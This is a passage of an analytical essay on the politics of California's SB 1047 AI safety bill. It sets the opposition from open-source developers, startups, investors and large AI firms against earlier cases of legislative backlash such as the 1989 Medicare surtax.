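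The renewable energy companies that should have defended the laws were often still too small to win. Texas was an exception because its wind industry grew quickly enough to become politically powerful.

The Breakthrough Institute objected that Stokes divides the participants too neatly into environmentalists and their enemies. Its best example is net metering, which pays households with solar panels the full retail price for the power they send to the grid. This helps people who can afford panels and leaves poorer customers with a larger share of the grid's costs. Libertarians have defended net metering alongside the Sierra Club, while utilities and advocates for low-income customers have opposed it. Some utilities have also supported clean-energy standards that reward their nuclear plants. This criticism strengthens the case for looking at how laws are designed, because the same companies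 changed sides when a law distributed its costs differently.

Uncertainty about what a law will do can mislead people in either direction. Ohio's utilities underestimated a law's effects, while many retirees in 1989 wrongly believed they owed a surtax. The direction of the error probably depends on who explains the law. The utilities relied on their own staff, who were busy with other matters, but the retirees heard about the surtax from an organisation that was raising money to fight it. A new and technical bill like SB 1047 could therefore pass unnoticed or frighten people it would not have affected.

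### Costly reforms that lasted

In August 1989, three months before it finished repealing the Medicare surtax, Congress passed a far more expensive law with much less trouble. Hundreds of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, had failed, and the federal fund that insured their deposits had a deficit of $75 billion by the end of 1988. The rescue law would cost at least $166 billion, or about $670 for every American, by an official estimate quoted in the Philadelphia Fed's *Closing troubled financial institutions*. The cost per person was close to the $800 that had enraged the retirees, although the surtax was an annual charge.

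People were angry about the savings and loan crisis, but they did not organise to undo the rescue. Nobody received a bill for $670, because the government borrowed much of the money and spread the cost over many years. The benefits went immediately to depositors, who kept their savings. Both parties had supported the deregulation and lax supervision that preceded the crisis, so neither had much to gain from an inquiry, and the subject hardly came up in the 1988 presidential campaign.

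The 1989 law abolished the industry's old regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which the Cato Institute described as the industry's official advocate in Washington. Some surviving associations that lost money under the new rules sued the government. The Supreme Court sided with them in 1996, but they sought compensation, and the law stayed in place.

By contrast, Patashnik counts the reaction to the Wall Street rescues during the Great Recession as a backlash. The money in 2008 visibly went to banks that many people blamed for the crisis, which may explain much of the difference.

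Airline deregulation is an even more useful comparison, because its costs and benefits were distributed in a way that ought to cause trouble. Before 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly where and what they could charge. Most of the large airlines and their unions wanted to keep this system, which protected them from competition. The passengers who would benefit from lower fares were scattered and unorganised. Congress deregulated the industry anyway, ending the board's control over domestic fares in 1983 and closing the board in 1985.

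Those who lost from airline deregulation then had no agency to recapture. Airlines rebuilt their networks to take advantage of deregulation, which made returning to the old rules expensive even for companies that had wanted to keep them. Some have called for regulation since, but *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) found little reason to regret the reform.

Patashnik's third comparison shows that people who suffer a concentrated loss can achieve little without allies. In 1981 Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. They had a union, and losing a job is a highly concentrated loss. However, *In Showdown with Air Traffic Controllers, the Public Sided with Reagan* (Piccorossi, 2011), published by the Pew Research Center, reports that 68 percent of respondents to a Gallup poll said controllers should not be allowed to strike. Even in union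 households, only 40 percent of people thought they should. With the public so opposed, other politicians had little reason to take up the controllers' cause.

### The suspect features

These cases point to five features that a drafter should worry about, although the evidence for them is uneven.

- Visible losses for an identifiable group have the most support. The Medicare surtax, the Cadillac tax and the renewable standards all gave particular people a reason to organise. Visibility may matter more than concentration, since the interlock spread its costs across every buyer of a new car and still failed within about a year, while the savings and loan rescue hid a much larger bill.
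- Uncertain coverage lets people believe that a law will hurt them when it won't. The retirees are the clearest example. In the clean-energy cases uncertainty had the reverse effect at first, so it is dangerous mainly when somebody has a reason to spread alarm.
- Costs that arrive before benefits leave a law with opponents and no satisfied users. This was true of the Medicare surtax and, in a weaker form, of the Affordable Care Act. Postponing the costs isn't a reliable cure, as the Cadillac tax showed.
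- Threats to a group's status, freedom or values can provoke people who lose little money. Resentment of coercion was obvious in the disputes over the interlock and the individual mandate, but both also imposed practical burdens, so these cases cannot show how much the insult mattered on its own.
- Beneficiaries who do not organise leave a law exposed at every later vote. Poorer retirees did not save the Medicare expansion, whereas hospitals and governors helped to save Medicaid's. Airline passengers never organised either, but the reform that helped them had closed the institution through which its opponents might have reversed it.

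A law to prevent rare disasters is especially likely to impose costs before it brings benefits, because companies start paying when they comply and the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen.

### Patashnik's advice and its limits

Patashnik proposed eight strategies for preventing backlash, including relying more on taxes that people barely notice and making a programme more progressive only after it is established. The Medicare surtax did the opposite on both counts. Other strategies target opponents by dividing their interests, co-opting some of the opposing party, and weakening the institutions that support "rent-seeking" groups, which use policy to extract money from everyone else. Closing the Civil Aeronautics Board is a good example of weakening such an institution.

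The remaining advice is for reformers to assess the risk of backlash while they are still designing a policy, notice when the policy threatens a group's identity or standing, and balance the demands of their party's activists against those of its less committed supporters. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, turned the first of these into a checklist of risk factors and warning signs. They wanted analysts to ask whether a policy would last as well as whether it had the votes to pass. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that such risks are often predictable in broad terms.

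Hiding a reform's costs works better on voters than on lobbyists. Patashnik acknowledged in the same interview that interest groups notice costs buried in regulations or the tax code. A less visible charge might have calmed the retirees, but an electric utility would soon have noticed it, and a large technology company has lawyers to find such costs in a bill.

Subsidies can avoid a popular backlash and still be cut when another party takes power. On Trending Globally in January 2024, Patashnik praised the Inflation Reduction Act, Joe Biden's 2022 climate law, for using "carrots rather than sticks". Democrats had learned from the reaction to their cap-and-trade bill, which would have made companies hold permits for their carbon emissions, and paid for clean energy instead. The new law had not provoked a comparable backlash by then, but in July 2025 a Republican Congress cut short many of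 its tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars.

There is also a democratic objection to making backlash impossible. Patashnik accepts that people should be able to fight back when a government imposes burdens on them, and that legislators learn from this resistance how strongly those people feel. A reformer who treats every objection as a problem of presentation may miss the ones that are correct. The Breakthrough Institute complains that net metering shifts costs to poorer households, which is an objection to the policy rather than to how it is presented.

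The greatest weakness of the advice is the evidence behind it. Scholars study the Medicare surtax because it failed spectacularly, so they knew the outcome before they looked for its causes. Plenty of laws with visible losers and unorganised beneficiaries have probably survived without attracting similar study. Patashnik remarked on the opposite bias, that people think government programmes are immortal because they notice only the survivors, such as Social Security. Both the failures and the survivors exclude laws that legislators never proposed because they feared the reaction.

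The cases without a backlash in *Countermobilization* only partly solve this problem, because Patashnik also chose them already knowing the outcome. There are only a handful of cases and at least five features that might cause a backlash, so several explanations will fit. Patashnik and Zelizer warned that no single variable could explain which policies become embedded.

Large samples give a better sense of how often programmes change or end. Patashnik cited a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell that followed federal programmes after their enactment. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of being substantially changed or ended, and about 15 percent had ended within 20 years. If one of the suspect features doubled the risk of ending, about 70 percent of the programmes with that feature would still exist after 20 years. These were mostly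 spending programmes, which have recipients to defend them, so the figures may overstate a safety regulation's chances of survival.

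## Why did open-source developers oppose the bill?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed nine opponents of SB 1047 before its hearing on 2 April, all of them business associations. By September, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and several well-known programmers also opposed the bill. These new opponents worked with models that larger companies had published, and they feared that the bill would discourage those companies from publishing more.

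### Derivative models in the March text

The committee was considering the 20 March version of the bill. Wiener's next amendments, in the 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), revised the definition of an AI model and deleted two stray words from the compute threshold. They did not change the March wording on derivative models and shutdown.

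The March text had no dollar threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computation. It defined a derivative model as a modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a combination of a model with other software. A copy counted as a derivative no matter how much it was modified, even if someone spent $50 million retraining it.

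Before training, the original developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it would make it much easier to cause roughly the same catastrophes as those in the final bill. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

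A developer that could make the determination would certify it to the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, and would then be exempt from most of the other duties. Wiener renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption" in the amended text of 16 April.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model but had to secure the weights, be able to shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, it needed reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from using it or a derivative to cause a critical harm. It also had to set reasonable requirements for people who made derivatives and, as far as reasonably possible, make harms traceable to the users responsible. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

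Even professional lobbyists disagreed about whom the bill covered. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the committee that the bill gave derivative models special treatment. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it covered "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". The bill's text supports Chamber of Progress, because the main duties applied only to models that were not derivatives. The definition of a developer also excluded end users and people who built applications on someone else's model. But exempting these people made the original developer responsible for what they might do.

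### Why a publisher cannot vouch for later copies

A company that sells access to a model without publishing the weights can record what customers ask, block those who misuse it, and fix a safeguard when someone bypasses it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see what other people do with their copies or change those copies, and deleting its own copy does not affect theirs. If it releases a corrected version, people can keep using the old one. A licence can forbid dangerous uses, but it will not stop someone who is planning a crime.

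Safeguards inside the model do not solve the problem either, because further training can undo them. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by changing the same weights that they later publish. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Blenders versus bombs, or why California's proposed AI law is bad* that there was no known defence against such retraining.

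A developer who publishes a model therefore has to vouch for the most dangerous version anyone could make of it. The developer can do this if the model would be of little use to an attacker even without its refusals, but not if the refusals are the only thing preventing a catastrophe. Some models fall between these cases, and their developers cannot tell how much capability a determined outsider could add.

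The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* complained that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The bill only required developers to "reasonably" exclude that possibility. However, nobody had settled what a reasonable effort looked like for a frontier model, and the federal standards agency was still working on its testing guidelines. The Senate committee, which supported the bill's aims, called the language on developers' obligations "arguably overly vague".

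### A $150 million model and a $1 million modification

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million and publishes the weights. A stranger then spends $1 million removing the model's safeguards.

The model used twice the threshold number of operations, so the March text covered it. At the developer's price per operation, the stranger's $1 million bought about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, or 1/75 of the threshold. The stranger's version was a modified copy, which made it a derivative model, so the stranger had none of the main duties.

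Before training, the developer would probably have been unable to rule out hazardous capabilities, and the committee expected most developers to be in the same position. The developer would have had to secure the weights, prepare for a shutdown and write its protocol. After training, it would have had to test the model in a way that accounted for experts fine-tuning it to bring out dangerous abilities.

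If experts removed a model's refusals and it still could not help someone cause a catastrophe, the developer could certify it and publish the weights. A stranger who then removed the refusals would have a model that answered more questions, but the developer would still have complied with the bill.

If the experts found that the model could help someone build a biological weapon once its refusals were gone, the developer could not certify it. The developer might still sell access through its own servers, where it could monitor users and keep the safeguards in place. But it could not publish the weights without an obvious risk that someone would remove the model's refusals.

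The bill was least clear about a third possibility, in which the experts found nothing but the stranger's version later helped someone carry out an attack. A certification would not have protected a developer that had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute or certain other bodies had identified it by the time of release. Everyone in the field knew that fine-tuning could remove refusals, so a developer that had not tested for it would not have been protected. If the stranger had used a new technique, the developer would have had a much better defence.

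But the text did not specify how hard the developer had to try. If its experts had spent $50,000 on fine-tuning, a court would have had to decide whether a $1 million attempt fell within the "reasonable margin for safety". The text also set no limit on how much retraining a stranger could do before the original developer was no longer responsible for the result. It was also unclear whether the developer had to report safety incidents involving the stranger's copy. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* treated the reporting duty as covering derivatives, but the March text mentioned only incidents "affecting a covered model".

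The bill gave developers some protection for honest mistakes, but it was poorly suited to those who published their models. A developer that wrongly certified a model before training it could avoid liability if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. But a stranger might reveal the error only after the 30 days had passed, and the developer could not stop other people from running their copies.

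The March text set maximum fines for a developer that broke the law at 10 and 30 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. The final bill kept the percentages but applied them to a different base. For this $150 million model, the maximum fines would have been $15 million and $45 million if none of the money went on wages. Unlike the final bill, the March text did not make these fines conditional on harm or an imminent threat.

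### Would downloaded models have contained a kill switch?

Some opponents believed the bill would require every copy of an open model to have an off switch that its developer controlled, which would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights. In a May coalition letter, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) told senators that developers "must build full shutdown capabilities into their models".

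The March text of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, with all its copies and derivatives, on all computers and storage devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person". This included machines provided remotely by agreement, such as rented servers. If the "person" is the developer, the duty applied only to machines the developer owned or rented, and the developer did not have to build anything into the model's weights.

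The bill's definition of "full shutdown" referred to computers in the possession of "a person" rather than "the developer". Someone could read that as any person at all, which would require a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model in the world. That reading is weak, because every computer is in somebody's possession, so the phrase would exclude nothing. The drafters probably wrote "a person" because companies that rented out large computing clusters also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown. Still, courts were to interpret the bill liberally to achieve its purposes, which gave a cautious lawyer some reason to worry.

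The Senate committee's analysis made the misunderstanding more likely. It described the requirement as a "kill switch" that would stop all copies and derivatives "on all computers and storage devices", and didn't mention that the requirement covered only machines in a person's custody. A programmer who read only this official summary would have concluded that publishing weights was incompatible with the law.

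The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, called the claim that it banned open-source AI one of the "dumb" objections in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, but admitted in a footnote that the definition was a little ambiguous. The magazine Asterisk had asked Wiener's office, which confirmed the narrower meaning. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that later amendments limited the duty to models "controlled by the developer".

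A related fear, that someone else could shut down a developer's modified copy, was partly right. The duty on companies that ran computing clusters applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, so the company might have been able to switch off a modified copy running on that scale. It could not have done so to someone using their own hardware.

### Changes or defeat?

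On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains open models, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers share such models. In the letter, which Mozilla (2024) published in full, they asked for "significant changes related to the legislation's fundamental structure" but did not ask legislators to reject the bill. They welcomed CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, and offered to help improve the rest of the bill.

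The three organisations wanted a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", the bill's standard at the time. They asked Wiener to reconsider the duty to identify tests that would give such assurance, especially for derivative models. They also wanted a legal requirement to update the compute threshold as larger models proved safe, and a broader definition of open-source AI. The bill's definition covered only models that people could freely modify and redistribute, but many developers publish weights with restrictions meant to prevent illegal or unsafe use.

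These requests match the provisions that affected open models, as one would expect if the bill's design caused the opposition. The March text counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, so the letter's main analogy does not fit that text well. The analogy was that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it, but people can also write ransom notes by hand.

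Mozilla's position hardened after the bill passed. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla acknowledged "many of the positive changes" but asked Newsom to consider the harm to open source and "pursue alternatives". The statement did not use the word "veto", though it is hard to see how else Newsom could have satisfied the request. Hugging Face and EleutherAI did not sign it, so it is not evidence that they wanted the bill to fail.

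The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and research organisations, raised concerns in May about the burden on open-source development and later said that a veto "would allow for a more balanced approach". IBM and Meta launched the alliance, so its statement should not count as independent of Meta's. Hugging Face was a founding member, but its own letter asked for amendments rather than a veto.

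Meta opposed the bill (Local News Matters, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation*, 2024) and had more at stake than the others because it published the weights of its Llama models and could afford to train one above the threshold. In a letter to Wiener, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Sherman also complained that the bill relied on standards that did not exist. He warned that it would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

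Leading individual developers mostly wanted a different kind of law. Jeremy Howard, who created the fastai software library and runs the research company Answer.AI, sent Wiener a personal submission in April. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) urged legislators to regulate high-risk uses of AI, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice, and leave the development of models alone. Ng took the same view, comparing a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a weapon. In *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, Ng said he would welcome a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography and more investment in safety research. Neither was likely to accept a bill that still made developers responsible for what their models could do.

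Besides the derivative provisions, Howard objected to the fees, the penalties, the mandatory shutdowns and the effect on California's economy. His submission compared models to word processors more than three months before Mozilla's joint letter did. This suggests that some arguments were circulating among opponents, although the comparison is obvious enough that Howard and Mozilla could have thought of it independently.

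Another of Howard's criticisms exposed a drafting mistake. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, argued that the law should apply to AI systems, meaning products in use, and not to the models inside them. The Assembly's privacy committee then told Howard that the definition had been meant for systems all along. The Senate committee's analysis supports this, showing that the March definition of an "artificial intelligence model" closely followed an international definition of an AI *system*. Changing one word would not have been enough, however, because other clauses referred specifically to a model's weights.

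### The cost that supporters intended

Senator Wiener said repeatedly that the bill was not an attack on open source. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that he told a sceptical audience at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, "I support open source." In May, Wiener (2024) invited amendments in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. On 1 July, Wiener (2024) said it was "false" that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases.

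That was true of the models that existed at the time. Wiener told the Senate committee that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, and did not yet have hazardous capabilities. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the supporters' website, also advertised a new advisory council for open-source AI. But under the March text, the council would have written testing guidelines for open models without hazardous capabilities and advised on tax credits for models below the threshold. Neither task would have helped someone who wanted to publish a frontier model that might be dangerous.

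In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander accepted that the bill would eventually stop companies from publishing the most capable models, unless someone invented safeguards that users could not remove. He replied, "Sounds . . . good?", because hardly anyone wants a model that can help build nuclear weapons to be freely available. Such a model is hardest to control when it has been published, because nobody can withdraw it after the first attack, so exempting open weights would have left out the case in which the bill's precautions mattered most.

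Howard answered that restricting openness would make AI less safe. Outside researchers can examine an open model for faults, and relying on a few large companies creates single points of failure. Openness does have these benefits, but they do not show that publishing every model is worth the risk. When outsiders find a bug in ordinary software, its developers can fix it in the next version, but someone planning an attack can keep the old version of a model. The supporters' case also had a gap, because they could justify keeping a dangerous model private more easily than discouraging the release of a harmless one whose developer could not prove it was harmless.

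How often that would have happened depends on how well tests can tell the two apart. Alexander expected testing to add less than 1 percent to the cost of training, or under $1.5 million for the $150 million model. That estimate does not include the legal risk if the tests were wrong, which is what worried the open-source groups.

Later amendments reduced this risk by limiting how much retraining a developer was responsible for and by clarifying the definition of a shutdown. They could not satisfy developers who believed that even the most capable models should be open, because letting companies publish dangerous model weights would have defeated much of the bill's purpose.

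## Why did startups, investors and large AI companies oppose the bill?

Hardly any startup would have trained a covered model. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that most AI startups, and everyone who built applications on other companies' models, would have "zero new duties". In June, more than 140 companies signed a letter against the bill anyway. Some of their fears came from clauses in the spring text that could have applied to small companies. Others were about the larger developers they relied on, or about how the law might later change.

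### A startup with a $20 million model

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed a second rule in the March text, in addition to the threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule covered a model below the threshold if its developer could reasonably expect it to match a 10^26 model on common benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Without this rule, a company could have escaped the law by training more efficiently.

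The California Legislature's April text tied the second rule to the performance of a model trained with that much computing "in 2024". Training methods improve, so a developer would have needed less computing each year to reach the same performance.

Suppose a startup planned to spend $20 million on computing for a new model. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million, so the startup could have afforded roughly 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. In 2024 that would probably have left its model well short of the standard. But if better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance every year (an illustrative assumption), $20 million would have been enough to meet the standard after about 2.3 years. The bill would then have covered the startup's model even if it was far behind the best models of the day.

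The startup would also have had to work this out before training, when the first duties began, by predicting the model's test scores. The Senate committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, and Wiener promised to clarify the definition.

The bill let companies behind the frontier certify a model as safe if it would be less capable than one that was plainly harmless or already certified by another developer. If its model didn't qualify, the startup would have had the same duties as the largest developers, including an annual certificate of compliance. If computing was its only cost apart from wages, the maximum fine would have been $2 million for a first violation and $6 million for a later one.

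By 5 June, Wiener had dropped the performance rule and added a minimum cost, so the bill covered a new model only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The bill no longer covered the $20 million model, however well it performed.

### The falling price of 10^26 operations

Anjney Midha, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that a fixed compute threshold would soon cover small developers because algorithms were improving and computing was getting cheaper. The table shows the effect of falling prices alone, assuming that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and that the price halves every two years. The cost after *t* years is then $100 million × (1/2)^(*t*/2).

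| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100 million | 1 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $12.5 million | 8 × 10^26 |
| 2032 | $6.25 million | 1.6 × 10^27 |

Under the March text, a startup with $20 million would have crossed the threshold between 2028 and 2030, even without better training methods. The cost floor had the opposite effect, because a model of any given size would eventually have become too cheap for the bill to cover. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) acknowledged that the legislature would have to change the law if dangerous models could be trained for less than the floor.

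Midha's argument therefore applied to the March text but not to the version in print on 19 June, when he made it. He knew about the cost floor but replied that nobody could say whether salaries, data or earlier training runs counted towards it. The text settled part of this by counting only computing, at average cloud prices, which excluded salaries and data. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, and seven other groups later made a better objection, that a true average would be hard to find because large customers negotiate their own cloud prices. That would have mattered to a developer close to the floor, but not to one spending $20 million.

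Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set out its legal case in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) claimed that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million. Its evidence was that many of them had raised more than that from investors, but raising that much does not mean spending it on computing for a single model. The firm also compared the threshold to export controls from the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than today's phones. Fixed thresholds do become outdated, but those controls measured speed, while SB 1047 counted total operations. At the speed the firm gave for an iPhone 14, the phone would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

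The firm was right about fine-tuning, however. Under the Assembly committee's June amendments, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model, regardless of cost. That much computing cost about $30 million in 2024, but on the table's assumption it would have cost $15 million by 2026. A startup with $20 million to spend on adapting someone else's model could then have become a regulated developer. The final bill exempted fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, but such a startup could still have been regulated.

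### Perjury and the new regulator

The bill's March text required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that a model was safe enough for an exemption. By June the exemption was being removed, but a senior officer still had to certify the company's compliance, also under penalty of perjury. The startup accelerator Y Combinator warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*.

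The jail claim was false. Perjury requires a person to knowingly make an untrue statement, so an honest but mistaken prediction would not have qualified. Wiener made this point in July, and the journalist Garrison Lovely called the claim "flatly untrue" in *Lies and deception*.

In August, Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about the law but made a narrower argument. It said an officer would have to swear to estimates, such as how much harm a model might cause and how likely the company's safety protocol was to fail. Lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less useful, and startups would have to pay outside lawyers for this advice. This was a reasonable complaint about the drafting, but a company without a covered model would not have had to certify anything.

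The perjury clause frightened people who would never have signed a certificate, much as the Medicare surtax angered retirees who did not owe it. A threat of prison is also easier to explain to a founder than a definition of computing cost.

The objection to the Frontier Model Division had more substance. The regulator would have issued safety guidance, charged developers fees to cover its costs, and advised the Attorney General on violations. The Assembly committee's amendments also let it reset the compute thresholds from 2027. Andreessen Horowitz complained of "unchecked discretion", but the committee had required the regulator to follow scientific evidence and widely accepted standards. The committee had also not allowed it to change the $100 million floor, so it could not have extended the law to a startup training a cheaper model from scratch.

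The regulator could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold, though. The committee had given it a reason to by noting that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text, could begin to change a model's behaviour. According to leaked figures, which may be unreliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on some 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A regulator that wanted to catch every dangerous modification might have set the threshold low enough to include many startups.

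### "Little Tech" and Wiener's reply

Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed SB 1047 since February, but startups and their investors became vocal only in late spring, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Y Combinator, which funds and advises young companies, took its first public position in June, in a letter. About half the companies it supported were working on AI by then. Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter the voice of "Little Tech" and said the founders had put it together in less than 48 hours.

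ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* counted more than 140 companies among the signatories. They objected to holding developers liable for other people's misuse, and to the compute threshold, the kill switch and the vague wording. They also predicted that developers would leave California because companies elsewhere would not have to follow the rules.

People could show strong feeling in two days, but they could not check a technical bill in that time. That same week, Midha said most people had not had the chance to read the bill and urged them to do so. The letter came about two weeks after the $100 million floor appeared. The signatories knew the text had changed, because they thanked legislators for earlier amendments, but they evidently did not expect the changes to protect them.

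Andreessen Horowitz campaigned through podcasts, social media and a website, and Midha asked Californians to call their Assembly members. Like Howard and Ng, he did not want the law to regulate models. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", so no redrafting of the bill could have satisfied him.

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He said that Y Combinator had been among the first organisations he consulted in 2023, and that neither firm had yet sent him a detailed proposal. He also responded to the prediction that companies would leave California, saying that the law would apply to any developer doing business there, wherever it was headquartered.

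Andreessen Horowitz answered that the text contained no such rule, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. This criticism of the drafting was fair, since the definition of a developer did not mention California. But the firm also argued that the bill placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a developer could avoid the bill by moving to Texas. Lawyers often make alternative arguments of this kind, but at most one of the two dangers, the burden on interstate commerce or the departure of developers, was likely to be serious.

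Neither side described the bill's liability rules accurately. Wiener pointed out that injured people could already sue AI developers under ordinary negligence law. He also said that the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047 only if a catastrophe occurred, but the June text also let the Attorney General act on an imminent threat to public safety. Andreessen Horowitz correctly said that the penalties and the power to have a model deleted were new, but wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The June definition of a developer included only those who trained a covered model or did a very large amount of fine-tuning.

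### What startups and their investors had to lose

Once the bill had a cost floor, few startups would have paid anything directly. The exceptions were those spending more than $100 million on a single model and those doing very heavy fine-tuning.

Many more startups depended on models that others had trained. *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, published by The Markup, reported that open-source models kept startups' costs down and gave them something to build on. If Meta had stopped publishing its largest models because of the duties on derivatives, these startups would have suffered even though the bill didn't regulate them. Andreessen Horowitz added that a startup could suddenly lose a model if the Attorney General had it shut down. That could also have happened to OpenAI's customers, but only in an emergency or after serious harm. The loss of future open models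 was the more realistic worry, and the cost floor didn't protect startups from it.

The fear that the law would expand is harder to assess. California legislators could have lowered the floor later, and Midha expected other states to copy the bill. But a legislature can tighten any law, so this fear could justify opposing almost any regulation. It was most reasonable where the bill provided for later changes, as with the fine-tuning threshold.

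An investor could have expected losses from the bill even if nearly every founder it backed had nothing to fear. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. If each of 100 companies had an independent 2 percent chance of one day training a covered model, a founder could reasonably ignore the risk, but the chance that at least one company would train such a model is about 87 percent. Venture capital funds also earn most of their profits from a few very successful companies, which would have been the most likely to outgrow the exemption.

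Some small companies and investors supported the bill. The Assembly committee's list of supporters included Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, and the venture funds Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures. Far more companies signed Y Combinator's letter opposing the bill.

### OpenAI, Google and the trade associations

The largest developers had no doubt that the bill would cover them, and they had already promised to do much of what it required. In 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House, including security testing before release. That year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that it was "vital" for companies working on the most powerful models to meet safety requirements.

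SB 1047 would have turned such promises into duties that a court could enforce. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what worried the companies. Gandhi had an interest in saying so, but it would explain why companies that accepted testing opposed a law requiring it.

Google warned legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Microsoft also sent a long letter. According to The Markup, the big companies said little about the bill's whistleblower protections and focused on its testing and safety requirements, which they said would impose costs on startups and small businesses. This argument was probably more effective politically than complaining about their own compliance costs.

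OpenAI came out against the bill in August, arguing that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate frontier AI. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), the senator's office said that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. Lovely likewise found few arguments against the bill itself in OpenAI's letter, which cited the opposition of Pelosi and other members of Congress. OpenAI's objection to state regulation in general counts against the idea that the bill's design provoked the company, since no amendment could have made the bill a federal law.

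The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations that made much more detailed objections. In the spring it argued that developers faced a "catch-22", because they had to certify a model before training it but could not test it until they had trained it. The Senate committee replied that this misread the bill, which let developers train an uncertified model under safeguards. The Assembly committee was more sympathetic. The coalition had identified a real oddity in the bill, and the committee quoted its complaint and abolished the exemption for certified models. This made the bill stricter, because the developer of every covered model now had the full set of duties.

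Some of the trade associations that opposed the bill had little to do with AI. By 18 June the Assembly committee listed 19 opponents, up from nine in April, and two more groups that would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. The 19 included associations for fuel retailers, title insurers and traffic barricade suppliers. Their members would not be training frontier models, and they may have joined the California Chamber of Commerce in opposing the bill as they would with other business regulation. This part of the opposition seems to reflect a general dislike of regulation that an AI bill would have faced however it was designed.

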